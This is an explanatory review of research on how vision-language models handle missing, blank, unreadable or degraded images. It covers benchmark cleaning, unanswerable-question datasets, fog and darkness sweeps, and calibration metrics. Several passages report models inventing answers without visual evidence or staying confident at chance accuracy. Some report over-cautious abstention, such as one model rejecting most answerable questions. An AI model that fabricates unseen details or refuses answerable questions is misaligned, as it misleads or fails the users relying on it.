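Benchmark designers often look for weak questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess, but this probably finds too few of them. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images, using two prompts. One didn't mention that the image was absent, while the other said that it had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason.

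Accuracy was lower with the guessing prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the prompt in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. The researchers suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while a model that behaves as if it had an image also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. In support of this, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions.

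It is hard to establish two distinct modes by testing one model with one wording of the guessing prompt. The notice could have lowered accuracy in some other way, such as by making the model less confident in its first choice. Either way, the advice for testers is to remove the image and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues turned the check into a procedure called B-Clean:

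1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training set, and remove whatever it gets right as well.
4. Run the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied it to three benchmarks and skipped the optional step. About three quarters of the questions disappeared.

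| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

B-Clean throws away many good questions. If three models pick at random among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. It would therefore remove about half of a perfect five-option benchmark through luck alone.

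It also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. All three models got these questions wrong without images, so many of them have wording that suggests a wrong answer. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score close to zero rather than 20%. This makes the very low MicroVQA scores hard to interpret. Asadi and colleagues caution that the results only allow comparisons among the models used in the cleaning.

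They also report that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on two of the three benchmarks. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, the gap between them was 1.1 points, or about five questions, so that swap may be noise.

Repeating the image-free run reduces the number of questions discarded because of a lucky guess. With four options, blind guessing gets a question right in at least four out of five independent runs only 1.6% of the time, so a tester can remove only the questions that a model gets right that consistently. Shuffling the options between runs keeps a model that habitually chooses "B" from appearing to know the answer. Open-ended questions about amounts, codes or names mostly avoid the problem because lucky guesses are rare, so even one correct answer without the image is suspicious.

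The accuracy without images is also a useful baseline for later tests. GPT-5.1 got 44% on MicroVQA without the images. If it scored 46% with heavily blurred versions of them, that would be only two points above the baseline, so it would be wrong to say that it could still read almost half of them.

### Whether a missing image predicts anything about a blurred one

A reasonable objection to testing with no image is that noticing a missing image is a different task from deciding whether a digit 5 pixels tall is legible. A model could learn to report an empty upload without getting any better at judging blur. A missing image is usually an upload fault, and a user who asks about "this receipt" clearly meant to attach one. Software can detect the fault by counting attachments before it calls the model. Asadi and colleagues found that models invented images less often in chat apps than through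 the API, which they take as a sign of such a safeguard, although the line about one attachment seemed to disable it.

If a model points out that no image arrived, the tester still knows almost nothing about how it will handle a smudged total. A failure is more informative. A model that invents a licence plate when there is no image will give a specific answer without visual evidence, so it may also invent one when the plate is blurred.

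Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of the same behaviour when an image is present. They ran two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, on each question with and without its image. If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply given with the image as mirage-like. If the model said it could not answer without the image, they labelled that reply as not mirage-like. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell the two groups apart.

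The researchers reworded each question four times to keep the probes from relying on the topic, and in both models they found cases where one version produced a mirage and another did not. A light rewording can therefore change whether a model reports a missing image, so it is worth trying several wordings of each test question.

On these matched pairs, probes that read the activations with the image present were right 57% to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier that read only the text of the replies was right 45% to 67% of the time. The probes did better in every setting, but only by slightly more than one percentage point for Ovis on MedXpertQA. Accuracy rose to between 71% and 97% when the researchers subtracted the activations without the image from those with it. Some of that gain comes from the design, because they had also defined the labels by comparing the runs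 with and without the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from the wording of the question. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. To measure how much the wording helps, they compared the probability of the correct answer *a* after the question *Q* with its probability after a bare "What is the answer?":

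PHI = log P(*a* | *Q*) − log P(*a* | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The wording of the VQA-RAD questions made the right answer less likely, but the models still produced mirages. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image for 2,909 of the 2,969 mirage-like examples in that benchmark.

If the proposal is correct, removing guessable questions makes a benchmark fairer but does not remove the second kind of mirage. That kind is more worrying for unreadable images, since a question's wording doesn't reveal a serial number or a receipt total. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the two kinds as a hypothesis, and their labels are only a rough guide to whether a model used the image, because a model that correctly sees no fracture may well give the same answer it would have guessed.

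*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which covers 12 models and 17 settings, including clean images, corrupted images and text alone. Models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or cues in the question, especially when the images were degraded or absent. Driving questions make this easy because "keep going straight" is usually a sensible answer.

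A blank image avoids the upload objection more directly. The model receives a real picture and a full set of visual tokens, but the picture contains nothing to read. Experiments with fogged images also use blank ones as a control. For a transcription model, the correct output is an empty page or a note that the page is blank.

Some current models fail even this test. In *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop*, Daniel van Strien (2026) reports that OvisOCR2, a vision-language model for transcription, responded to a blank page from an 1881 Russian entomology journal by writing "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times, until it reached its output limit. Three other models wrote the same sentence once on a blank page and stopped.

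The single sentence is the more dangerous output. Software can catch 1,490 repetitions by checking the file's length or how well it compresses, and van Strien gives code for both. One ordinary sentence passes those checks. A reader would recognise this one, a famous typing exercise, as out of place in a journal about insects, but a plausible line about beetles would be much harder to catch. The blank pages in an archive, which the people scanning it would normally ignore, are therefore useful test material.

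## Choosing questions the image cannot answer

Users more often send a photo that lacks the detail they are asking about, such as one digit on a receipt, than a blank page or no photo at all. Testers can collect such questions from people who needed the answer, or make them by changing an image, a question or a list of options. Either method can leave clues that let a model decline correctly without looking for the missing detail.

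### Questions from blind photographers

The VizWiz app let blind people take a picture with a phone, record a spoken question about it and get an answer, often from a sighted stranger. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) turned 31,173 of these questions into a public dataset and collected ten new answers to each from crowd workers.

The workers could decline to answer by writing "Unsuitable Image" if the photo was too poor to use, for example because it was all black or too blurry, or "Unanswerable" if the photo did not contain the answer. Gurari and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if at least half of its ten replies were one of these, which gave 28.63% of the dataset. The share depends on the criterion. A breakdown by answer type in the same paper gives 34.6%, and *From Knowing to Abstaining* reuses only the VizWiz questions that at least seven of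 ten workers declined.

Blur and poor framing are common in VizWiz because the blind photographers could not check their pictures before asking. A finger might cover the lens, or the expiry date might be on the other side of the carton. For 28% of the photos, at least two of the ten workers called the image unsuitable. The person asking can't compare the answer with the carton, so an invented expiry date is especially likely to go unnoticed.

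The photo alone often shows that a VizWiz question is unanswerable. Gurari and colleagues trained classifiers to rank questions by how likely they were to be unanswerable. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 30. A classifier that used only the image scored 64, and adding the question raised this to 71.7. An app can use that signal to ask for another photo. In a test, however, a model could do well by declining whenever a photo is blurred, even if the question is only about the colour of a shirt.

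VizWiz also under-represents documents. To protect privacy, the researchers removed photos of financial statements and prescriptions, along with 578 poor-quality photos that software might have sharpened enough to reveal personal information. A made-up number would do the most harm in images like these.

### Altering images, questions and options

Making unanswerable questions gives a tester more control, but the changes often fail to make the question unanswerable. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *UNK-VQA*, took questions about everyday photos and altered each in one of five ways:

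- They replaced a noun in the question, such as "bridge" with "tunnel".
- They negated the question.
- They swapped the photo for a similar one without the relevant object.
- They covered the object with a black patch.
- They covered the object with another part of the same photo.

At least three people then judged each of the roughly 10,000 results. *From Knowing to Abstaining* reports that 5,045 of 11,036 altered questions could still be answered. Black patches worked best, but 39% of the questions about covered objects remained answerable. A tester who assumes that blacking out an object makes a question unanswerable would mislabel these.

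Many of the successful alterations also have little to do with what a model can see in the image. The most common reason people gave for calling a question unanswerable was that the question was unclear. A negated question, for example, can have countless right answers. UNK-VQA therefore partly tests whether a model notices that a question is unclear.

Models from 2023 did badly on it. Four open models were between 31% and 55% accurate at judging whether a question was answerable. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-4V scored 58% on the same task and 30% when it had to respond freely. Calling every question unanswerable would have scored about 54%.

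Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, altered multiple-choice questions to make them unsolvable. Their benchmark, MM-UPD, has 2,095 of these questions. In 820 the correct option is missing, in 919 all the options come from a different question, and in 356 the photo comes from a different question. Each question also has a solvable version, and a model succeeds only if it gets both right.

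GPT-4V correctly answered 80.0% of the ordinary questions in the group with missing options, but succeeded on only 49.0% of the pairs. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 74.4% to 0.6%, because it almost always picked one of the wrong options when the correct one was missing. In the 2025 conference version, Miyai and colleagues still found that most models struggled.

Most of MM-UPD is irrelevant to the problem of unreadable content. When the right option is missing, the photo may still show the answer clearly. Only the 356 questions with the wrong photo use an image that lacks the answer, and a wrong photo is much easier to notice than a smudged digit.

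In *TUBench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much easier it is for models to recognise unanswerable questions when the original photo is replaced with another. Four models recognised between 60% and 84% of 50 unanswerable questions that people had written about specific photos. They recognised 96% to 98% when the photos were replaced with random ones, and 88% to 94% when the replacements were chosen by hand to resemble the originals. GPT-4o rose from 60% to 98% with random photos, so a tester who used only swapped images would have greatly overestimated how well it recognised missing evidence.

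### Leaving out the information that matters

TUBench has 2,354 questions, 1,151 of them unanswerable, about photos, tables, geometry diagrams and screenshots of code. The researchers left out information in ten ways, such as blanking a cell in a table or cutting off a line of code. For the photos, people wrote questions about details that were hidden, indistinct or outside the frame. Gemini-1.5-Pro was the best of 28 models at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with an accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

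The best F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions was 60.5, lower than the 65.4 that labeling every question unanswerable would have given.

The photo questions show which kinds of missing evidence models overlooked. The table gives the share of questions that each of four models judged correctly.

| Why the photo doesn't answer the question | Gemini-1.5-Flash | Gemini-1.5-Pro | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
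|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something hides the evidence | 50.0% | 58.8% | 55.9% | 50.0% |
| The evidence is outside the frame | 58.6% | 58.6% | 51.7% | 36.2% |
| The detail is too indistinct | 86.9% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 73.8% |
| Sizes or positions are unclear | 83.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| The photo gives no indication | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.3% | 87.1% |

Models did better with indistinct details, such as book titles too small to read, than with hidden or cropped ones, possibly because a partly hidden group still looks complete enough to support an answer. For example, if only two of five people in a row have visible shoes, and both pairs are black, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether everyone is wearing black shoes. The question groups are small, though, and the percentages in the first row are consistent with just 34 questions.

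A correct refusal can also rest on a mistaken reading of the image. He et al. checked 50 of Gemini-1.5-Pro's replies to unanswerable questions by hand, and only 44% had both the right answer and a correct explanation.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but some later ones have done no better. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, Qwen3-VL-Plus averaged 64.7% on TUBench, below the older Gemini model. It recognised missing table cells fairly well, at 78.5%, but was close to chance on geometry problems with a missing condition.

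*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger set of free-form questions, with more than 12,000 items of four types that passed several rounds of filtering and human checks. Most of the 28 models the researchers tested failed to decline when they should have. The image strongly affected whether a model declined, so the researchers argue that training the language side alone won't solve the problem.

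### Photographing the same scene twice

Black patches and blanked cells look artificial. For the visibility benchmark VB, Tripathi instead retook each photo after one physical change, such as moving closer to a sign or shifting whatever hid a room number. Each of the 100 scenes also has two versions of a question. The answer to "Is the sign text clearly readable in this photo?" might be no for the distant shot and yes for the close one, and the reworded version reverses those answers.

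GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of nine models, with combined scores of 0.728 and 0.727 out of 1. Six of the nine handled a reworded question better than a changed photo. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the original photo correctly, it also got the reworded question right 87% of the time, but the changed photo only 66% of the time. Some models may therefore be better at following the wording of a claim about visibility than at checking it against the photo.

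VB does not directly measure whether models decline when they should. Models can abstain, but each of the 300 scored claims is either clearly true or clearly false, so abstaining is never the best reply. GPT-5 abstained on 78 of them and was right on 85% of the rest. Tripathi also sent the closed models photos of 3,024 by 4,032 pixels, which some services shrink, so an answer that a sign was unreadable may have been correct for the copy the model received.

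### VAD-R: unedited photos with missing evidence

VAD-R, the benchmark published with *From Knowing to Abstaining* in September 2026, uses unaltered natural photographs. One question is about the number on a blue billboard that is too far away and out of focus to read.

The researchers built the benchmark in three steps:

1. An AI model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, wrote questions about photos from DOCCI, a collection with detailed descriptions. It also explained why each question could or could not be answered. After a first check for quality, 30,386 questions remained.
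2. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict from the question alone whether the photo would answer it. They kept roughly the third of questions on which the classifier did worst, which left 8,357, including 4,066 labelled unanswerable.
3. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, compared those 4,066 with the photos and scored how sure it was that the evidence was missing. Only 926 scored at least 0.8. The researchers added the same number of answerable questions, for a total of 1,852.

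The second model rejected three quarters of the supposedly unanswerable questions at the last step. It may have rejected some valid questions out of caution, but the figure suggests that testers should check a model's own list of unanswerable questions before using it. A human expert then checked the labels of 100 questions from the test portion and judged 93 correct, six wrong and one borderline.

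Each unanswerable question has one or more of six labels for what is missing.

| Missing evidence | Questions | Share of the 926 |
|---|---|---|
| Too small, or too little resolution | 485 | 52.4% |
| Hidden or not visible | 410 | 44.3% |
| Cut off or outside the frame | 106 | 11.4% |
| Unreadable or indistinct text | 103 | 11.1% |
| Not in the scene at all | 88 | 9.5% |
| Requires knowledge that no photo could show | 16 | 1.7% |

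Most of the benchmark therefore concerns details that are hidden or too small to make out, so it matches unreadable content better than the older sets do. It covers text less well, since reading text and symbols accounts for 14% of all the questions, while counting accounts for 44%. Models are tested on only the 300-question test portion, which has 21 unanswerable questions about text or symbols. The researchers used most of the other questions to train models with their method, Rep2Act.

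### When half of the question gives the label away

Just as a question's wording can give away the answer without the image, it can also give away that a model should decline.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* tests four benchmarks for this kind of leak. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the question and any options without the image, or the image without the question. They trained a small classifier on the model's activations to predict whether the full item was answerable. If the label depends on the image and question together, the classifier should do no better than always guessing the more common label.

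| Benchmark | Accuracy from the question alone | Accuracy from the image alone |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | 90.2% | 54.4% |
| TUBench | 68.7% | 60.9% |
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| VAD-R | 48.2% | 47.6% |

The worst leak is in MM-UPD, where the classifier identified questions with a missing option 99.8% of the time without seeing the photo. A shorter list of options is one likely clue. The classifier was also right 98.1% of the time on questions with unrelated options. This is less clearly a flaw, because anyone can tell without the photo that a list of cities doesn't answer a question about colour. But it does mean that a high score on these questions is weak evidence of what a model can see.

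In TUBench, the classifier could predict from the wording alone whether a photo question was answerable 78% of the time. People writing unanswerable questions tend to ask about particular things, such as whether a television is larger than 15 inches. For the table questions, the image alone was enough to predict the label 99.7% of the time, because only the tables for unanswerable questions had a blank cell.

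He and colleagues had looked for this second leak by blanking irrelevant cells in answerable tables. They concluded that it wasn't there, because the models they tested answered about as well as before. Both findings can be true, since the blank cells were a reliable clue that those models had not learned to use. A model trained on the tables, or a classifier that reads a model's activations, would probably learn to use it, and its score would then be misleading.

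VAD-R's result looks better than it should because the researchers had already removed the questions that a classifier of the same design, reading the same model, could predict from the wording. Another classifier might find clues that this one missed. The leakage test also had only 300 VAD-R questions to learn from, compared with more than 15,000 MM-UPD items. UNK-VQA's near-chance figure is in some ways stronger evidence, since it comes from 11,036 questions.

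### Answering a question and judging whether it has an answer

The main experiment in *From Knowing to Abstaining* tested 11 models on the same questions in two ways. In the direct version, the model received only the photo and the question. In the explicit version, it first received the prompt "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" and had to reply yes or no.

When asked the unanswerable questions directly, the eight open models declined an average of 11.4% of them, and the three closed models declined 16.3%. When asked explicitly whether the same questions could be answered, the open models flagged 78.0% as unanswerable and the closed models flagged 94.9%. The table shows these averages and the results for some of the individual models.

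| Model | Unanswerable questions declined when asked directly | Unanswerable questions flagged when asked explicitly | Answerable questions wrongly flagged when asked explicitly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
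| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Average of eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Average of three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 31.6% |

The last column shows that part of the improvement is just greater caution. Claude-Haiku-4.5 flagged almost every unanswerable question, but it also rejected more than 60% of the answerable ones. When asked directly, the open models declined none of the answerable questions and the closed models declined only 2%.

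But greater caution can't explain the whole change. A model that said "no" more often without looking would reject answerable and unanswerable questions at the same rate. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 89.4% of the unanswerable questions and 9.9% of the answerable ones, so it could usually tell them apart. Yet it answered most of the unanswerable ones when nobody raised the possibility that they couldn't be answered. The experiment doesn't test whether a training reward for guessing is the cause. Another possible cause is that a direct question suggests the asker believes the answer is in the picture.

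Several features of the experiment affect how far the figures apply:

- A judge model sorted the direct replies into those that declined for lack of evidence and those that didn't. A reply such as "probably three, but it's hard to see" might count as an answer, so models may have expressed more doubt than the direct figures suggest.
- The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, had also selected the unanswerable questions, which probably helped its own score in the explicit version.
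- The three closed models are smaller, cheaper ones, so the results may not hold for the strongest models available.

How often models declined also depended on the type of question. In the direct version, every model declined fewer than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions. Gemini-3.8-Flash declined 10 of the 21 unanswerable questions about text and symbols, but 5 of the 63 about counting. Models may be better at detecting that a word is illegible than that some objects are out of sight.

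These results change how to read the older benchmarks. TUBench offers "Unanswerable" as a possible reply, so its scores are closer to those from the explicit version than to how models behave in ordinary use. *Dr. No* (2026), a November study of ways to make models abstain, still uses UNK-VQA with an explicit "Unanswerable" option.

Even a small hint can help some models and hurt others. When Miyai and colleagues added "None of the above" to the questions with a missing option, LLaVA-1.5's success on pairs rose from 0.6% to 38.8%, while LLaVA-NeXT-34B's fell from 53.2% to 29.9%. Instructing models to choose that reply when no option was right helped them spot unsolvable questions, but most then got more of the ordinary ones wrong.

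### Putting together a test set

A tester with a few dozen suitable photos can avoid most of these problems by reusing the photos and the questions. For example, if one receipt has a legible total and a smudged date, and another has the reverse, asking for both details on both receipts gives four test items.

| Question | Receipt A: total legible, date smudged | Receipt B: date legible, total smudged |
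|---|---|---|
| What is the total? | Answerable | Unanswerable |
| What is the date? | Unanswerable | Answerable |

Each receipt and each question appears once in an answerable pair and once in an unanswerable one, so neither the receipt nor the question alone is enough to tell which kind a pair is. A model that declines whenever the receipt has a smudge gets two of the four right, as does one that always answers. VAD-R has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions but doesn't match them this way.

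The rest of the procedure is short:

1. Use photos like those the system will receive, and record why each detail is missing. Re-shooting a scene from further away or with something in front of it leaves fewer artificial clues than editing the file.
2. Give every unanswerable item an answerable twin, with the same question about a clearer photo or a different question about the same photo. Where possible, use the four-way arrangement above.
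3. Check for shortcuts by training one classifier on the questions alone and another on the images alone. Keep related items together when dividing them into training and test groups. With 100 test items, a classifier that has learned nothing can easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so only a result well outside that range is clear evidence of a leak.
4. Have at least three people try to answer each question from the image at the size the model will receive. Ask them to write down the answer, because several people who independently read the same correct date have shown that it is legible. Set aside the items on which they disagree.
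5. Put the question to the model as a user would, without an "unanswerable" option or a warning that some details may be missing. Then ask separately whether the image answers the question. A model that fails only the direct version can often recognise the gap but doesn't act on it, whereas one that fails both may not have noticed that anything was missing.

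## Degrading images step by step

A set of legible and smudged receipts can show whether a model declines when it should. It doesn't show how bad the smudge has to be before the model starts declining, or how many wrong amounts it gives before then. To find out, a tester can take clear images, lower their quality in steps and ask the same questions at each step, recording four things:

- accuracy
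- internal confidence, the probability the model assigns to the answer tokens it produces
- verbalized confidence, which the model states in words or as a number
- the abstention rate, the share of questions it declines when it has the option

Ideally, as accuracy falls, both kinds of confidence fall too and abstention rises. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured all four in artificial fog. For most of their models, abstention rose as accuracy fell, but neither kind of confidence fell with it.

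### Fog measured in metres

The researchers took 1,000 photos from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and chose ones with a vehicle or outdoor object so that fog would be plausible. They changed each pixel according to a standard equation for fog:

*I* = *J* × *t* + 0.8 × (1 − *t*), where *t* = e^(−3.912 × *z* / *V*)

*J* is the pixel's brightness in clear air and *I* is its brightness in fog, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The fog has a brightness of 0.8. *z* is the distance to the object, *V* is the visibility, and *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The constant 3.912 is the natural logarithm of 50, so an object at distance *V* keeps 1/50 of its contrast, the conventional limit of visibility.

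The photos came without distances, so the researchers estimated them with another AI model. The typical scene was 13.8 metres away. At that distance, 42% of the light gets through when visibility is 62.5 metres, 3% when it is 15.6 metres and 0.1% when it is 7.8 metres. In an ordinary 8-bit image file, 0.1% is less than one step of brightness, so rounding erases the object. Closer objects disappear only at lower visibility.

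Fauzan and Surya started with fog that limited visibility to 250 metres, then halved the visibility seven times, down to 1.95 metres. After adding the fog, they drew a red box around one object so that its position stayed clear, and asked what was in the box. The model chose from four options, so chance accuracy was 25%. They measured internal confidence as the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all four letters. In separate runs, the model could abstain by choosing a fifth option, worded either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know".

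They tested five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size. They tested two of the models on only the first 400 or 600 photos. The table shows averages for one of the others, Qwen3-VL-2B.

| Visibility | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Verbalized confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
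| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 66% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

At 1.95 metres, all five models were close to chance, with accuracies from 24% to 31%. Four of them still had an average internal confidence of 68% to 84% and a verbalized confidence of 61% to 100%. Gemma-4-E2B's verbalized confidence averaged 100%. Only Qwen3-VL-4B's verbalized confidence fell appreciably, from 95% to 61%.

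Unlike the other four models, SmolVLM2 had an internal confidence that fell along with its accuracy. That confidence was already low on clear photos, at 70% compared with 85% accuracy. The model's output never included a stated confidence that software could extract.

### Calculating the blind spot

Fauzan and Surya summarize the delay between losing accuracy and losing confidence in one number, the blind-spot width:

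*W* = log₁₀(*V*_acc / *V*_aware)

*V*_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its value on clear photos to chance. *V*_aware is the visibility at which confidence has fallen halfway to chance or, for abstention, the rate has risen halfway to 100%. If *W* is zero, accuracy and confidence (or abstention) reach their halfway points at the same visibility. A positive *W* means that, as the fog thickens, the model's accuracy falls before its confidence falls or its abstention rate rises.

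For Qwen3-VL-2B, halfway between 99% and 25% is 62%. Accuracy was 74% at 15.6 metres and 38% at 7.8 metres, so it reached 62% a third of the way through that halving. This gives *V*_acc = 15.6 / 2^(1/3) = 12.4 metres. The halfway point for internal confidence is 62.5%, but the average never fell below 80%. The researchers therefore used the end of the sweep as the highest possible value of *V*_aware:

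*W* ≥ log₁₀(12.4 / 1.95) ≈ 0.80

All four confident models had a *W* of at least 0.79 for internal confidence, meaning that visibility would have to fall more than sixfold beyond the halfway point for accuracy before confidence reached its own. *W* is more trustworthy than the figures in metres, because an error that doubled every estimated distance would double the visibility at both halfway points and leave *W* unchanged.

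The sixfold figure still understates the problem. When the researchers replaced the photo with plain grey, Qwen3-VL-2B's internal confidence was still 82%, and the other three confident models also stayed above their halfway points. Thicker fog would therefore never have lowered their confidence to the halfway point, so the lower bound on *W* mainly reflects where the sweep ended.

The researchers repeated the sweep with a simple model of clear water, which absorbs red light about 28 times as strongly as blue. Accuracy again fell to chance while the same four models stayed confident, although Qwen3-VL-4B again lowered its stated confidence.

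### Blank and shuffled controls

The grey image is one of two controls. It keeps the red box, the question and the options, so accuracy above chance would mean a model could guess from those alone. The other control pairs each question with a clear photo of a different scene. This photo looks normal, so it also tests whether a model can answer correctly by assuming that a street scene probably contains a car.

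Neither shortcut helped much. The models got 24% to 30% right with blank images and 25% to 29% with shuffled ones. Qwen3-VL-2B also scored 25% in the thickest fog, so it was getting nothing useful from the photo.

Testing blank images in a pilot with 200 photos revealed a bias in the answer options. The models scored only 11% to 16% on these images, well below chance, because some kinds of object were more likely to be wrong options than right ones. For the main study, the researchers chose the wrong options so that each kind of object was about equally likely to be right or wrong.

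The blank image is also the simplest test of an abstention option. Qwen3-VL-2B chose "too unclear" for 85% of the plain grey images. When "I don't know" was the only way to decline, it chose that for only 45% and named an object in more than half.

### How the question affects abstention

The option that gave a reason, "too unclear", worked clearly better than "I don't know" for Qwen3-VL-2B and at least as well for the other three models. At 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "too unclear" 85% of the time and "I don't know" 53% of the time. The rates were 97% and 85% for InternVL3.5-2B, 95% and 88% for Qwen3-VL-4B, and 92% and 91% for Gemma-4-E2B.

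Offering a "too unclear" option also leads models to decline questions they could answer. SmolVLM2 chose it for 96% of the clear photos, so its perfect abstention in thick fog is not evidence that it can recognise an unclear image. At 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-4B got 74% of questions right when it had to answer, but declined 64% when it was allowed to. Since it got only 26% wrong when forced to answer, at least 38% of all questions were ones it declined despite being able to pick the right answer, sometimes by luck. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how a scoring rule weighs refusals against errors.

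Qwen3-VL-2B abstained when it was given the option of saying the image was too unclear, but the same hint didn't lower the confidence it stated. On 300 photos, the researchers asked two models for their confidence and told them to give a low number if the image was too unclear. At 1.95 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B stated an average of 96% and InternVL3.5-2B 90%.

Yes/no questions nearly eliminated abstention. The researchers asked whether the object in the box was, for example, a car, once with the right category and once with a wrong one. At 7.8 metres, the four confident models chose "too unclear" for between 1% and 10% of these questions. In the thickest fog, they answered "no" nearly every time instead of abstaining, which made them 50% accurate because "no" was correct for half the questions.

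The models may answer "no" because they treat "Is it a car?" as "Can you see a car?", and "no" is a reasonable answer to that question when the image is obscured by fog. But a user who asks whether there is a car ahead could take the same "no" to mean that the road is clear. A tester who uses only yes/no questions could also wrongly conclude that a model never abstains, when it does abstain on questions with several options.

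### Standard fog levels stop too early

Testers often use ready-made corruptions such as ImageNet-C, a widely used set that includes fog at severities 1 to 5. Fauzan and Surya matched each severity to the visibility that leaves the same contrast in the photo. The median visibilities were 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 metres. In their own fog, accuracy did not fall halfway to chance until visibility dropped to between 12 and 16 metres. At all five severities, the models stayed within five percentage points of their accuracy on clear photos.

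A benchmark built on those severities would have shown that all five models cope well with fog, but it wouldn't have tested how they behave when they can't resolve the image. The matching is approximate, because the same severity affects different photos very differently, and the researchers chose this measure of contrast only after their planned one failed. But the accuracy figures don't depend on the matching. A degradation test should continue until accuracy is no better than with a blank image, because before that point steady confidence may be justified.

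### Photographs that are too dark

Phone photos usually have other problems. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and resampling (shrinking an image and enlarging it again). The study applied three levels of each to 100 food photos and asked two models of about 2 billion parameters to pick the dish from four options.

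Qwen2-VL-2B stayed at least 87% accurate in every condition except the darkest, which reduced brightness to 15% and added noise. In that condition, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while its verbalized confidence fell by 3 percentage points and its internal confidence by 6. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%. As in the fog study, accuracy fell sharply while confidence barely changed.

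The size of the collapse is doubtful, however. A companion study, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), again tested Qwen2-VL-2B at full precision on 100 photos from the same collection, with the same darkness settings. This time the model got 60% right in the darkest condition. Ferdous does not explain the difference. Scoring is one possible cause, because the companion study explicitly accepts a bare dish name even when the model omits the requested "Answer:" label. The earlier scoring may have missed some of those replies and counted right answers as wrong. The darkest images were still among the hardest in both studies.

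### Why calibration error can hide a useless signal

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Researchers often measure it with expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

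Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and states 90% confidence every time. All the answers fall into one group whose confidence matches its accuracy, so the ECE is zero, a perfect score. But the stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't help anyone decide which ten to check.

Suppose another model also gets 90 right, but states 99% for each right answer and 60% for each wrong one. Its ECE is worse:

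0.9 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.1 × |0 − 0.60| = 0.069

Yet a user who checks every answer below 80% will catch all ten errors.

AUROC captures this difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the second model scores a perfect 1.

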